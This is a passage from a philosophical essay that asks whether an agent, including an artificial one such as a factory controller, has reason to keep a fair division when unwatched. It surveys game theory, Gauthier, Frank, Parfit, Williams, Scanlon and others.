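When p is above the threshold, A has reason to keep to the agreed division, but that division needn't be equal. Suppose A and B have settled on 6 units for A and 4 for B. If A takes 8 instead, it gains only 2, and a contest would leave it 3 a round worse off. At d = 0.9, a discovery rate of 7.4% is enough to give A reason to comply, compared with 17% for equal shares. B has no reason to fight either, since 4 is better than 3. So the unequal bargain is easier to maintain than the equal one. A division that gives A only 4 can last too, but it needs a discovery rate of about 44%.

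This illustrates the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. In one common form, it says that when patient players repeat a game indefinitely and observe each other's moves, any division that gives each player more than they could secure with everyone else against them can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone. Players can therefore sustain cooperation, but the division need not be fair, since the reasoning that keeps A to 5 units can also lead B to accept 4.

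The British economist Ken Binmore starts from this surplus of stable bargains. According to Ślepowroński (2025), in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, Binmore thinks that fairness evolved as a way of choosing among equilibria quickly. In one of his examples, Adam and Eve choose among ten places to meet, three of which stand out. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2.

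| Place | Adam gets | Eve gets | Why they might choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | each gains the same amount, 24, by meeting |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | equally strong bargainers with no norm of fairness would end up here |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | the total, 58, is the largest |

Self-interest gives both of them a reason to go to any of the three once they expect the other to be there, but it doesn't determine which one. Binmore thinks that people choose by asking, in effect, what they would agree to if they didn't know which of the two they would be. Rawls proposed this device, the "original position", for choosing principles of justice. Binmore treats it as a description of an evolved habit. People rarely stop to bargain, and instead go straight to a division that such bargaining would have produced.

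Binmore suggests that the habit began as insurance. A hunter who doesn't know whether he or his cousin will come home with meat does well to agree beforehand to share it. At the store, an agent with an even chance of being in A's position or B's expects 5 units on average from exploitation and 5 for certain from equal shares, so it will choose equal shares if it dislikes risk. On his account, families shared this way first. Some people then treated strangers like relatives, perhaps by mistake, found that it worked, and carried on. As evidence that the habit is partly genetic, he cites hunter-gatherer societies in places as different as Greenland and the Kalahari, which share widely and mock, ostracize or even kill members who try to dominate. The similarity is striking but doesn't establish a genetic cause, since small groups with little to store and plenty of weapons might face similar problems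 everywhere and find similar solutions without inheriting them.

Binmore doesn't think fairness binds anyone against their interests. According to Ślepowroński, Binmore is interested in a social contract only so far as keeping it is best for the parties. The shares it produces also depend on how a society weighs one person's gains against another's, and those weights change as the society evolves. Ślepowroński accepts the evolutionary account for the sake of argument but still thinks it fails to justify the egalitarian policies Binmore wants it to support. Binmore's explanation of why people settle on fair shares therefore gives the knave no new reason to keep the bargain when nobody is looking.

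### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to supply that reason. He starts from the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Chung's two equally strong people were in. If both players pursue their own ends directly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that this has led Gauthier and others to think the game reveals something important about morality. Gauthier concludes that a rational person would accept a constraint on pursuing her own ends.

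Gauthier calls an agent with the constraint a constrained maximizer. It does its part in a joint plan if the plan is roughly as good for it as a fair bargain and it expects to do better by cooperating than it would if everyone acted separately. It refuses to cooperate if it recognizes that the other party is a straightforward maximizer, an agent that always does whatever is best for itself at the time. The two types can behave the same way while a relationship lasts, because both have reason to protect future cooperation. They differ in the final round, when a constrained maximizer still cooperates with another constrained maximizer.

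Whether this disposition pays depends on how well agents can recognize one another. Gauthier supposes that people are "translucent", which means that others can judge their dispositions reliably but not perfectly. His calculation has agents meeting in pairs. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, and the victim gets 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u and mutual refusal n, with u greater than n. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, there is a chance m that they recognize each other and cooperate. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, there is a chance e that it misjudges the other and loses out. In all other meetings both sides refuse. The expected payoffs are then

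constrained: n + rm(u − n) − (1 − r)en

straightforward: n + re(1 − n).

The constrained disposition pays better when

m/e > (1 − n)/(u − n) + (1 − r)n/[r(u − n)].

Suppose u is 2/3 and n is 1/3. The condition becomes m/e > (1 + r)/r, so if half the population is constrained, m must be more than three times e. If m is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and constrained maximizers average 0.43 and the others 0.40. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, the ratio must exceed 11. With the same m and e, constrained maximizers then average 0.30 and the others 0.35.

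At these values of m and e, agents have reason to become constrained if and only if more than a third of the population already is. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, suggests that the case for constraint holds only for a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. Gauthier's calculation treats r as fixed, but if other people are also choosing their dispositions rationally, r depends on what they choose. Showing that constraint benefits an agent among people who are already constrained doesn't explain how a population of rational agents would become constrained.

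Another problem is that the best disposition might be one that looks constrained but isn't. Gauthier's argument needs successful fakes to be rare. Capraro and Halpern (2016) offer a formal model of why people might not trust themselves to fake it. In their model, a player may believe that his decision to defect will show, for example because the other player will sense his guilt. They use this to explain why people in experiments cooperate even when defecting would leave them better off whatever the others did. But a player who cooperates because he expects his guilt to show has an ordinary instrumental reason, which he would lose if he came to believe he could hide his guilt.

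### Becoming fair because it pays

If others can see an agent's character, the agent may benefit most from being fair without considering whether fairness is useful. The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). For ventures in which they couldn't detect cheating, people want partners who would feel guilty about cheating, not partners who are honest only when it benefits them. Feelings like guilt show in ways that are hard to fake, so people who have them attract partners. They benefit overall, even though these feelings sometimes stop them from taking a gain.

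Hume had made a similar suggestion that depends less on other people noticing. He asks readers to imagine that they could shape their own dispositions however they liked, and to consider which desire would best support their happiness. Hume recommends benevolence, which is pleasant to feel, pleasant to remember and likely to win goodwill. A person could take this advice for entirely self-interested reasons and end up caring about others for their own sake.

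So an agent can have instrumental reasons to come to value fairness for its own sake, and those reasons don't make the value any less intrinsic. Someone who thinks fairness is good only as a means may therefore have to conclude that the agent should value it as an end.

The philosopher Derek Parfit denied that this makes each fair act rational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill the man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by them. It is rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

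Suppose B will share its store only with an agent that would take 5 even when unwatched, and that B is good at telling which agents would. A makes itself into such an agent, and B lets it in. Later B looks away, and A knows that taking 8 would have no further consequences. A already has access to the store because it became fair, and taking only 5 now adds nothing to that. If Parfit is right, A can't justify taking 5 now on the grounds that it was sensible to become the sort of agent that does.

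The force of Parfit's objection depends on what changed in A. Gauthier's constrained maximizer may still care only about its own payoffs and merely limit how it pursues them. The objection is strong against such an agent, because in the unwatched round the limit frustrates everything it wants. Frank's honest partner and Hume's benevolent man, however, have acquired a new end. If A now wants equal shares for their own sake, taking 5 achieves something it wants, and an instrumentalist can't object that A acquired this want for the sake of profit. A critic could still doubt that equal shares are worth wanting, but that is a criticism of the end, which instrumentalism doesn't allow.

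A's concern for fairness also has to last while A still wants steel. If A can drop that concern whenever B isn't watching, B is cooperating with a knave. If A can't drop it, or cares too much about fair shares to want to, the change is real, and A will lose some steel because of it.

### Those who cannot hit back

Frank's argument, like Gauthier's, works only if the partner's cooperation is worth having and the partner can withhold it. The store calculation works only if B can fight. In *Of Justice*, another section of the *Enquiry*, Hume considers what people would owe to those without such power. He imagines rational creatures who live among human beings but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. Humanity would require people to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain people's treatment of them, and the creatures could own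 nothing except by permission. Hume's reason is that justice exists because it is useful, and here it would have no use.

Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), notices that Hume describes these creatures using words that seem to belong to social life, such as "command" and "obedience", while denying that they share a society with their masters. Society in Hume's sense includes only people who are roughly equal, whose interests help shape the rules.

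Hume thinks animals are plainly in this position. He says that Europeans' superiority over the people he calls "barbarous Indians" tempted them to imagine that they stood to those people as humans stand to animals, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He adds that in many nations men have reduced women to something like slavery, though women have commonly been able to break the men's alliance. He doesn't present the Europeans' conduct as just. But under his theory, it was unjust only if the people they conquered weren't really powerless. Most people would say that the conduct would have been at least as bad if those people had been powerless.

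Hobbes's theory has the same gap. Under one of his laws of nature, people making peace may not claim any right they wouldn't let everyone else keep. Hobbes notes that the Greek word for breaking this law is *pleonexia*, the greed that drives Thrasymachus's tyrant. He argues for equal terms on the ground that people are equal by nature or, if they aren't, that they think they are and won't make peace on any other terms. This argument gives nobody a reason to offer equal terms to someone too weak to refuse worse ones.

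The political philosopher Brian Barry pressed this objection in *Theories of Justice* (1989). He calls theories of this kind "justice as mutual advantage", and argues that people ordinarily think justice matters especially where power is very unequal. A theory on which justice stops applying in those cases seems to be about something else. Gauthier's bargain has a related problem, since children and disabled people who can't add to the joint product have nothing to bargain with.

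Inequality can distort a bargain even when nobody is helpless. Gauthier's bargainers start from what each would get without an agreement, and in simple cases each gives up the same proportion of the most they could hope to gain. If A and B are dividing 10 units and a contest would give them 3 each, they agree on 5 each. If A is stronger and a contest would give it 5 and B only 1, A gets 7 and B gets 3. Gauthier tries to prevent this by adding a proviso that nobody may bring to the bargain what they gained by making others worse off, so A can't count what it would win by force. This makes the starting point fairer, but a strong A can ask why it should accept the proviso. If the only answer is that bargaining from threats is unfair, the bargain already depends on the fairness it was meant to explain.

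A defender of mutual advantage can reply that power rarely lasts. The weak can band together, as in Chung's democracy of the weak, and B may be stronger next year. These are good reasons for A to be fair when they apply, but they work by increasing the harm A can expect to suffer for exploiting B. If that expected harm is small enough, A has no reason left to be fair to B, though it may still have reason to be kind.

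### Arvan's bargain with future selves

An agent's bargain with itself might protect those who can't retaliate. In *Neurofunctional Prudence and Morality*, Arvan (2020) starts by observing that people making serious decisions often want to know whether they will regret them. They can't know, because they can't foresee everything they will come to care about. A person who cheats a stranger today may stay selfish, or may change, as St Augustine did, and regret it.

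Arvan thinks that a person can partly solve this problem by acting only on interests that all her possible future selves could agree to share. Some of these selves are selfish and others care about other people or animals, so the bargain among them must fairly balance her own interests against those of anyone she might come to care about, including beings with no power over her. Arvan derives principles of fairness from this bargain, such as principles against coercing any sentient being and in favour of helping those who need and want help.

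The derivation starts from prudence but ends in a principle that the agent should aim at this agreement for its own sake. Arvan's prudent person is therefore in much the same position as Frank's honest partner, and if her ends haven't changed, Parfit's objection applies to her too.

The step that gives every possible future self a say is also hard to accept, because prudent people usually give likely futures more weight than unlikely ones. Suppose A thinks there is a 1% chance that it will come to care about B. Taking 3 extra units is then a bad bet only if the regret would be as bad as losing more than 300 units. Arvan replies that the future is profoundly uncertain over a whole life, and that prudent people learn to treat wrongdoing as a risk never worth taking because the regret can be so severe. This is plausible for betraying a friend but less so for taking a few units from a store.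 It also assumes that the agent's concerns can change. If the factory controller's goal is fixed and the controller knows it, none of its possible future selves cares about B, so none will object when it takes 8.

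## Parfit and Scanlon: reasons that do not depend on desires

Derek Parfit and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon think B's loss is itself a reason for A to take only 5 units, even if A doesn't care about B and nobody will ever find out. They therefore reject the view, shared by every account from Hobbes to Arvan, that A has reason to leave B its share only if doing so serves something A wants or may come to want.

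### Williams: no reason without a motive

The best-known defence of the view Parfit and Scanlon oppose is *Internal and external reasons*, a 1979 essay by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. He distinguishes two ways of understanding the statement "A has a reason to do this". On the internal reading, it is true only if A has some motive that the act would serve, while on the external reading it can be true whatever A's motives are. Williams argues that external claims are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

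On Williams's internal view, people don't always have reason to do what they want. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink what is in the bottle, though he thinks he has. Besides desires, Williams counts loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction among a person's motives, many of them unselfish. Deliberation can find means to ends, but it can also settle which of two aims matters more, and vividly imagining what an act would involve can create or destroy a desire. So A lacks a reason to take 5 only if no sound deliberation from its present motives would lead it to take 5.

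Williams's main argument is that a reason must be something a person can act on, and that it must then help explain what they do. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he should join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If the family tradition were an external reason, it would be a reason even while Owen remained unmoved, so the fact that it is a reason can't by itself explain anything he does. He would have to come to believe that it is a reason by deliberating correctly, but he has no motive from which such deliberation could start. If he had one, the reason would have been internal all along. Williams concludes that the family's claim is "bluff", at least once they admit that none of Owen's motives supports it.

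The argument works only if every new motive that deliberation produces comes from an old one. An opponent can deny this, since people come to see that an argument is valid without first wanting it to be, and perhaps Owen could come to see in the same way that some fact counts in favour of an act. Williams says he sees no reason to suppose this possible, which is a fair challenge but does not prove it impossible.

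*Internal and external reasons* (Harrison and Craig, 1998) explains that, on Williams's view, the requirements of justice give a person a reason only if she happens to want to be just. Williams discusses free riders, people who enjoy a shared benefit without helping to provide it, and says that the trouble with an egoist is not usually irrationality. But someone with a sense of fairness does have a reason to contribute, because somebody must and there is no reason to leave out any particular person. Williams thinks it makes sense for a society to bring people up with this motive, partly because those who raise them have it themselves. So A's designers may have good reason to give A a sense of fairness, although without one A has no reason to be fair.

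This restriction fits a concern that runs through Williams's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he wanted moral theory to avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects. A demand unconnected to anything a person cares about seems likely to alienate them in this way.

### Object-given and subject-given reasons

Parfit spent much of *On What Matters* (two volumes in 2011 and a third in 2017) arguing against views like this one. He calls a reason subject-given if it comes from a fact about the agent, for example that an act would fulfil one of her desires, or that she would want to do it after informed deliberation. A reason is object-given if it comes from a fact about the thing she might want or do, for example that it would relieve someone's pain. Parfit rejects the subjectivist view that all reasons for action are subject-given,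 and thinks that none are.

If so, a great many people are wrong about why they should do what they do. Parfit's *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) explains how this could happen. The two kinds of theory usually recommend the same acts, because most of what people want is worth having. Desires are also accompanied by other facts that provide reasons. Someone who wants to hear a concert will enjoy it, and will be upset to miss it. For Parfit, the enjoyment and the upset, rather than the desire, provide the reason to go.

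The theories disagree about reasons for having a desire in the first place. A subjectivist can say that the factory controller should want steel because steel raises output, but if output is the controller's final goal, the subjectivist has no further reason to give for wanting output. Parfit asks what makes output worth wanting. If nothing does, the controller has no reason to pursue it, and so no reason to take the steel, however efficiently it turns steel into output.

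Object-given reasons to be fair to B depend on how B's share affects B, so B's life must be able to go better or worse. Suppose that B is a person who lives off the store. If B were a machine, its owner would bear the loss. On Parfit's view, the fact that B will go hungry on 2 units is a reason for A to take 5, whether or not B can see what A is doing.

### The agony argument

Parfit imagines someone who knows that some event will later put him in agony. Even after ideal deliberation, this person has no desire to avoid the agony, and it wouldn't interfere with anything else he wants.

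1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it.
2. Someone could know all the relevant facts, deliberate without error, and still have no desire that avoiding future agony would serve.
3. If all reasons are subject-given, that person has no reason to avoid the agony.
4. So not all reasons are subject-given.

There may well be nobody like this, as a subjectivist might object to premise 2, but Parfit needs only a possible case. Subjectivism is a claim about what makes something a reason, so it should give the right answer about imaginary people too. The more serious worry is that we may not be able to trust anyone's intuitions about such a strange mind.

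Premise 3 faces a different objection. Parfit counts a sensation as agony only if the person having it intensely dislikes it, so the man will want it to stop once it starts. A subjectivist could say that this future desire gives him a reason now. This reply answers the example but changes the theory considerably, because most subjectivists appeal only to an agent's present desires. If a desire the man doesn't yet have can give him a reason, the subjectivist needs to explain why B's desires can't give A a reason.

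David Sobel develops the point about dislike in *Pain for Objectivists*. Two people can have reason to choose different flavours of ice cream, and the flavours alone don't explain why. Part of the explanation seems to be that one of them likes chocolate, and she doesn't need a reason to like it. If liking can create a reason, disliking agony might create the reason to avoid it, and dislike looks rather like a desire. Parfit distinguishes liking or disliking a present sensation from wanting something in the future. This distinction defends his example, since the man has no such want now, but it gives less support to the claim that no reasons at all come from a person's attitudes.

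Williams would reject premise 1. He discusses someone who has no interest in something he needs, such as medicine that would preserve his health. If this indifference involves no false belief and would survive any amount of deliberation, Williams says, the man has no reason in the internal sense to take the medicine. He adds that we seldom know this about anyone, and that when we insist the man has a reason, we may well be assuming that at some level he wants to be well. This assumption could explain some of the appeal of premise 1. But many people still find the premise obvious after setting the assumption aside, and Parfit is relying on that reaction.

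Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish anything about fairness, because it concerns only a person's own agony. An egoist can accept every step. Parfit treats rational egoism as an objective theory, since it tells people to promote their own good whether or not they want to. The argument extends to B only with the further premise that what gives B a reason to avoid hunger also gives A a reason to prevent it. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) accepts this premise, holding that people have reason to care as much about some other things, such as other people's well-being, as about their own. The premise is plausible, because hunger is no less bad when it is someone else's, but the agony argument doesn't support it.

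### Future Tuesday Indifference

Parfit's other famous example, from *Reasons and Persons*, is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and that he will be the one who feels it.

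1. After flawless and fully informed deliberation, this man most wants the agony on Tuesday.
2. If all reasons are subject-given, he therefore has most reason to choose it.
3. But he has most reason to choose the mild pain, because the day of the week doesn't affect how bad pain is.
4. So not all reasons are subject-given.

Unlike the man in the agony argument, who merely lacks a desire, this man has a definite preference. It seems absurd, yet a subjectivist has to approve of his acting on it.

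Sharon Street, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), thinks the absurdity fades once we imagine the man in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, describes one of her two readings of the case, in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation for that Tuesday. He then resembles two agents, one of whom exploits the other, since his earlier selves arrange for his Tuesday self to suffer. On the other reading, his preferences don't change, and he doesn't mind the pain even while he has it. He is then more like a patient on a drug that makes pain bearable, and it is doubtful that he is in agony at all.

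Chappell thinks there is a third reading, probably the one that best suits Parfit's purpose, in which the man hates the pain all through Tuesday and still stands by his choice. He really suffers and has no inner conflict, so neither of the other explanations accounts for the sense that he has chosen badly.

Street uses the term "ideally coherent eccentrics" for agents whose strange values fit together perfectly. Another example, which she borrows from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula whose aim is to make other people suffer. Street thinks an agent's reasons depend on what follows from its own values, so she accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people. She adds that such a being would be so alien that our feelings about ordinary cruel people are a poor guide to it. On her view, the rest of us can still have excellent reasons to lock it up.

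Parfit answers that a set of aims can be consistent and still mistaken, because the victims' suffering counts against torturing them. He and Street agree that Caligula's aims are coherent but disagree about whether coherent aims can be mistaken. The factory controller that takes B's steel is a milder case. On Street's view, it has no reason to leave B 5 units if nothing in its values supports doing so.

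### What the wide view asks of A

A reason to be selfish could still outweigh an object-given reason to be fair. A reason is sufficient if no opposing reason outweighs it, and decisive if it outweighs all the opposing ones. In Parfit's Earthquake example, you and a stranger named Black are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. Parfit thinks that if the choice were yours, you would have sufficient reason to choose either. Saving your leg is much better for you, but dying is much worse than losing a leg. But if Black is young and can expect a good life, she doesn't have sufficient reason to die to save your leg.

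Parfit's wide view generalizes from cases like this. When what is impartially best conflicts with what is best for the agent, the agent often has sufficient reason to do either. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought there was no truth about whether impartial or self-interested reasons are stronger. In *Conflicting Reasons*, Parfit (2016) replies that there are such truths, but they are imprecise. In his view, impartial moral reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones, but people sometimes have sufficient self-interested reasons to act wrongly.

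If 2 units leave B hungry and A would merely stockpile the extra 3, A's reason to take them is weak, and B's hunger probably outweighs it decisively. If A needs 8 units about as badly as B needs 5, A may have sufficient reason either to take them or to leave them. The calculation of when fairness pays had a sharp threshold, but the wide view gives no exact point between these two cases at which exploiting becomes reasonable. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, explains that when two things are only imprecisely equal, improving one of them slightly need not make it better than the other. So if A's reasons for taking 5 and for taking 8 are imprecisely equal, raising the 8 to 8.1 might not give A more reason to exploit than to take 5.

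Parfit's claim is much weaker than Plato's, since Parfit doesn't say that fairness is always in A's interest, or even that A always has decisive reason to be fair. But his claim applies to an agent that wants only steel.

Critics doubt that the position is stable. Smith, in *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason*, argues that Parfit's own account of reasons strongly favours Sidgwick. At the store, for example, saying that A's good and B's good each provide reasons doesn't tell us how to weigh one kind of reason against the other. Parfit also defends a moral theory on which an act is right if the best set of rules permits it. Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, argues that people don't always have sufficient reason to do what this theory requires. If so, either the theory is false or morality sometimes requires things that people lack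 sufficient reason to do. A rule against unwatched taking could well be one of the best rules, but A would still need a sufficient reason to follow it in a particular case.

The wide view also affects what B can object to. In the 2002 lectures, Parfit takes from Kant the principle that it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to. If people could rationally consent only to what is good for them, nearly every act that affects two people with conflicting interests would be wrong under this principle, including saving Black. On the wide view, you could rationally give up your leg for her, so the principle permits saving her.

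At the store, B could rationally agree to equal shares, but not to going hungry so that A can stockpile. If A were much poorer than B, B might rationally agree to hand over 3 units, but it wouldn't follow that A may take them without asking. Parfit says someone might share a poor robber's aim and still object to the robbery. In *Responses* he adds that many acts are wrong because people haven't actually consented to them, even if they could rationally have consented.

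### Scanlon's test

For Parfit, reasons come mostly from how well people's lives go. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon focuses on what people can justify to one another.

Scanlon (2014), in *Being Realistic About Reasons*, begins with the same basic idea of a reason, a consideration that counts in favour of something, and doesn't think anyone can define it in simpler terms. He defends the claim that there are irreducibly normative truths about reasons. He treats being a reason as a relation between a fact, an agent, the agent's circumstances and an action. At the store, the fact is that B would have only 2 units, the agent is A, the circumstances are that there is no witness, and the action is taking 5. The fact can be an ordinary one about the natural world. But according to the view he calls reasons fundamentalism, the claim that this fact counts in favour of that action can't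 be reduced to ordinary facts or derived from the bare idea of a rational agent.

According to Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it is one that someone could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we ask how living under it would affect people in each position and what objections they would have. We then compare these with the objections other people would have to the alternatives. Someone can reasonably reject the principle if their objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to some alternative.

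One principle for the store permits anyone who can safely take more than an equal share to do so, while another requires equal shares even when nobody is looking.

| Principle | Who objects | What that party gets | What the other principle would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take more if it is safe | B | 2 | 5 |
| Keep to equal shares | A | 5 | 8 |

Each party's complaint concerns a loss of 3 units, so the size of the loss doesn't decide the matter. For Scanlon, the strength of a complaint can also depend on how badly off the person making it would be, and B with 2 units would be worse off than A with 5. B can also object that under the permissive principle she could never rely on her share or plan around it, while equal shares leave A secure. B can therefore reasonably reject a principle that permits taking 8, and A can't reasonably reject one that prohibits it, so taking 8 is wrong.

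The result depends on what the units are for. If 5 units would leave A starving and B could live comfortably on 2, A would have the stronger complaint, and equal shares would be unfair. The test determines both the fair shares and what A owes B.

Scanlon separates what is reasonable from what it would be rational to say in a negotiation, so whether B can reasonably object doesn't depend on how much harm she can do. He imagines neighbours discussing water rights with a landowner who already controls most of the water and doesn't need their cooperation. It would be reasonable for them to insist that everyone is entitled to some minimum supply, but it might not be rational, since the landowner could lose his temper and leave them worse off. On Scanlon's account, the weaker B who had to settle for 3 units under Gauthier's rule may still have to accept them, but she has been wronged.

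The test has a problem when an agent takes a little from each of many people. Suppose 1,001 people have 5 units each, and one of them can gain 10 units by skimming 0.01 from each of the others without their noticing. Scanlon compares individual complaints and doesn't add them together, so her complaint against a ban on skimming looks a thousand times stronger than anyone else's complaint against allowing it.

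One answer is that a principle has to apply to everybody. If all 1,001 people may skim, each gains 10 units and loses 10, so nobody is better off. But this doesn't help if only one of them is able to skim, as only A is at the store. Parfit would let the victims combine their complaints. In *Responses*, he considers a principle that gives one person twenty more years of life rather than giving a thousand others five more years each. He argues that the thousand could reasonably reject it because together they would lose 5,000 years. In the skimming case, adding up the complaints produces only a tie, since 10 units are at stake on each side. Scanlon can break the tie by saying that the victims may reject a principle because it favours one person arbitrarily. This seems right, but then the test relies on an idea of fairness that it doesn't explain.

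The test, which some researchers have adopted as a model for AI, also needs an account of why anyone should care about passing it. A review in The New York Review of Books describes contractualist duties as ones people owe to each other in recognition of their equal status. Scanlon thinks people have reason to want to live with others on terms that nobody could reasonably reject, much as they have reason to want real friends. Keeping to fair shares is part of this relationship rather than a means to it. If A secretly takes 8, A no longer has this relationship with B, even if B thinks nothing is wrong. So on Scanlon's view, A has a reason to value fairness as an end.

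### Having a reason and being irrational

Parfit and Scanlon both distinguish the reasons an agent has from the agent's rationality, so A can have decisive reason to take 5 and take 8 without being irrational. Williams calls his opponents' claims bluff because he thinks they imply that A must be irrational in such a case.

Parfit says that reasons depend on the facts, while rationality depends on what the agent believes. If someone falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to. If a patient doesn't know that a dangerous treatment would save her life, it would be irrational for her to take it, although she has most reason to. In *On What Matters*, Parfit says that rational agents respond to apparent reasons, which come from beliefs that would give the agent a reason if they were true.

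Scanlon uses "irrational" more narrowly, only for people whose attitudes or actions go against their own judgements. Someone who thinks she should stop smoking but lights another cigarette is irrational in this sense. If she instead doesn't think her health gives her any reason to stop, she is mistaken but not irrational.

Suppose A has decisive reason to take 5 and takes 8. The two views then give these verdicts.

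| A's state of mind | Parfit | Scanlon |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know that B will go hungry | not irrational | not irrational |
| Knows it, but doesn't think it counts against taking 8 | not fully rational | not irrational |
| Knows it, thinks it should take 5, and takes 8 anyway | irrational | irrational |

Parfit and Scanlon differ in the middle row. For Parfit, once an agent knows the relevant facts, what it has most reason to do is also what is most rational for it to do. If A's reasons for taking 5 were only sufficient, Parfit would find nothing irrational in taking 8. For Scanlon, an exploiter can know everything about B and ignore decisive reasons without being irrational. We can still criticize it for failing to see what B's hunger means, even if we find no flaw in its reasoning.

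So Williams and Scanlon agree that an exploiter need not be irrational, but they disagree about whether it is overlooking a reason. Parfit came to think that Williams didn't have the concept of a reason that Parfit was using, in which case some of the argument between the two of them was about different things.

The third row raises its own problem. If a judgement that one has a reason is just a belief, it isn't obvious why ignoring it should be irrational, or why it should move anyone. Kurth (2018), in *Being realistic about motivation*, argues that Scanlon can't explain this because he has no theory of the mind that links such judgements to motivation. Kurth looks for the link in theories that treat emotions as a kind of thought with motivating force. An agent without emotions, such as an artificial one, might need some other link.

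### Could desires give everyone the same reasons?

A subjectivist could try to show that everybody has some reason to be fair because of what they already want. Mark Schroeder attempts something like this in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote something she desires. For example, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go, because he loves to dance, but not for Bradley, who can't stand it.

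Schroeder suggests that some facts are reasons for everyone because they would be reasons whatever a person desired. If she lost any particular desire, her others would still support the same reason. He can therefore hold that every reason depends on some desire and still say that a person has a reason to help someone in need whatever she wants. He also denies that a reason is only as strong as the desire behind it, so a moral reason could be strong even for someone who barely cares.

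The connection is hard to find in the cases that matter. When B is watching, her hunger helps explain why taking 5 promotes the controller's output, because a hungry B will fight. At the unwatched store, nothing connects her hunger with output. Schroeder sets a very low standard for promoting a desire, which makes connections easier to find but also produces reasons that hardly anyone would recognize. He accepts, for instance, that you have a reason to eat your car because it contains iron, though one so weak that mentioning it would be misleading. If A's reason to feed B were that weak, it wouldn't matter much. Schroeder needs to show both that the reason exists and that it has real weight for an agent with only one goal.

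### Are such reasons mysterious?

Many philosophers reject reasons that don't depend on desires because they can't see how such reasons would fit into the world. J. L. Mackie said in *Ethics* (1977) that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need a special faculty to detect them.

Scanlon replies that each subject has its own standards for deciding what exists. There is a prime number between 4 and 6 by the standards of mathematics, and nobody needs to search the physical world to confirm it. As The New York Review of Books explains, Scanlon rejects the assumption that a standard from outside mathematics or morality has to settle whether numbers or wrongness really exist. His view doesn't imply that everything people talk about exists. Claims about witches fail because they imply predictions about physical events that science has shown to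 be false, whereas the claim that B's hunger is a reason implies no such predictions.

Parfit argues similarly in *Responses*. Arithmetic would not be false if there were no numbers, and he thinks normative truths likewise don't commit us to any claims about what the world contains. The comparison helps with the worry about strange objects. It does less to explain how we know normative truths, since mathematicians have proofs and generally agree, while philosophers have disagreed about Thrasymachus for over two thousand years.

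Street sharpens the problem of knowledge by arguing that evolution shaped what people value and favoured whatever helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was true. If there are independent truths about reasons, she says, it would take a remarkable coincidence for our beliefs to match them. Parfit answers that evolution also shaped the abilities Street uses to argue, and that some moral beliefs don't look like products of natural selection, such as the belief that everyone's well-being matters equally. That belief might still be a by-product of selection, for example if evolution made people both averse to suffering and inclined to generalize. Street's objection counts at least as strongly against intuitions in favour of egoism, because it is very easy to imagine evolution producing them.

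Some critics accept truths of this kind but doubt that reasons are the most basic normative things. John Broome defends this position in *Reason fundamentalism and what is wrong with it*. Even if he is right, A could have just as much reason to leave B her share.

### Korsgaard: norms from agency itself

Christine Korsgaard hopes to explain reasons without relying on desires or independent truths. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that an agent who can reflect has to decide whether to act on each impulse, and can do so only by relying on some conception of who it is. By treating its choices as worth carrying out, it commits itself to valuing its capacity to choose. Korsgaard also argues that reasons are essentially shareable, so A can't consistently treat its own capacity as a source of reasons and ignore B's. If this works, every reflective agent is committed to treating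 others fairly simply by acting. The step from A to B is the most disputed, because A could apparently value its own capacity to choose without valuing anyone else's. David Enoch objected in 2006 that if being an agent requires this commitment, someone could ask why they should be an agent and not a "shmagent", something very similar that acts without accepting the commitment. Korsgaard's defenders reply that nobody can ask for a reason without already being an agent. But if the factory controller can't reflect on whether to pursue its goal, Korsgaard's argument doesn't apply to it.

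## What keeps people fair, and which of it artificial agents lack

Glaucon predicted that anyone who had the ring of Gyges would use it, but he had no way to check. Economists and psychologists have since built rough laboratory versions of the unwatched store, with money instead of steel. We can learn from their experiments what people's fairness depends on, and so what an artificial agent would need to behave the same way, though the experiments can't settle whether people have reason to be fair.

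### Dividing money in the laboratory

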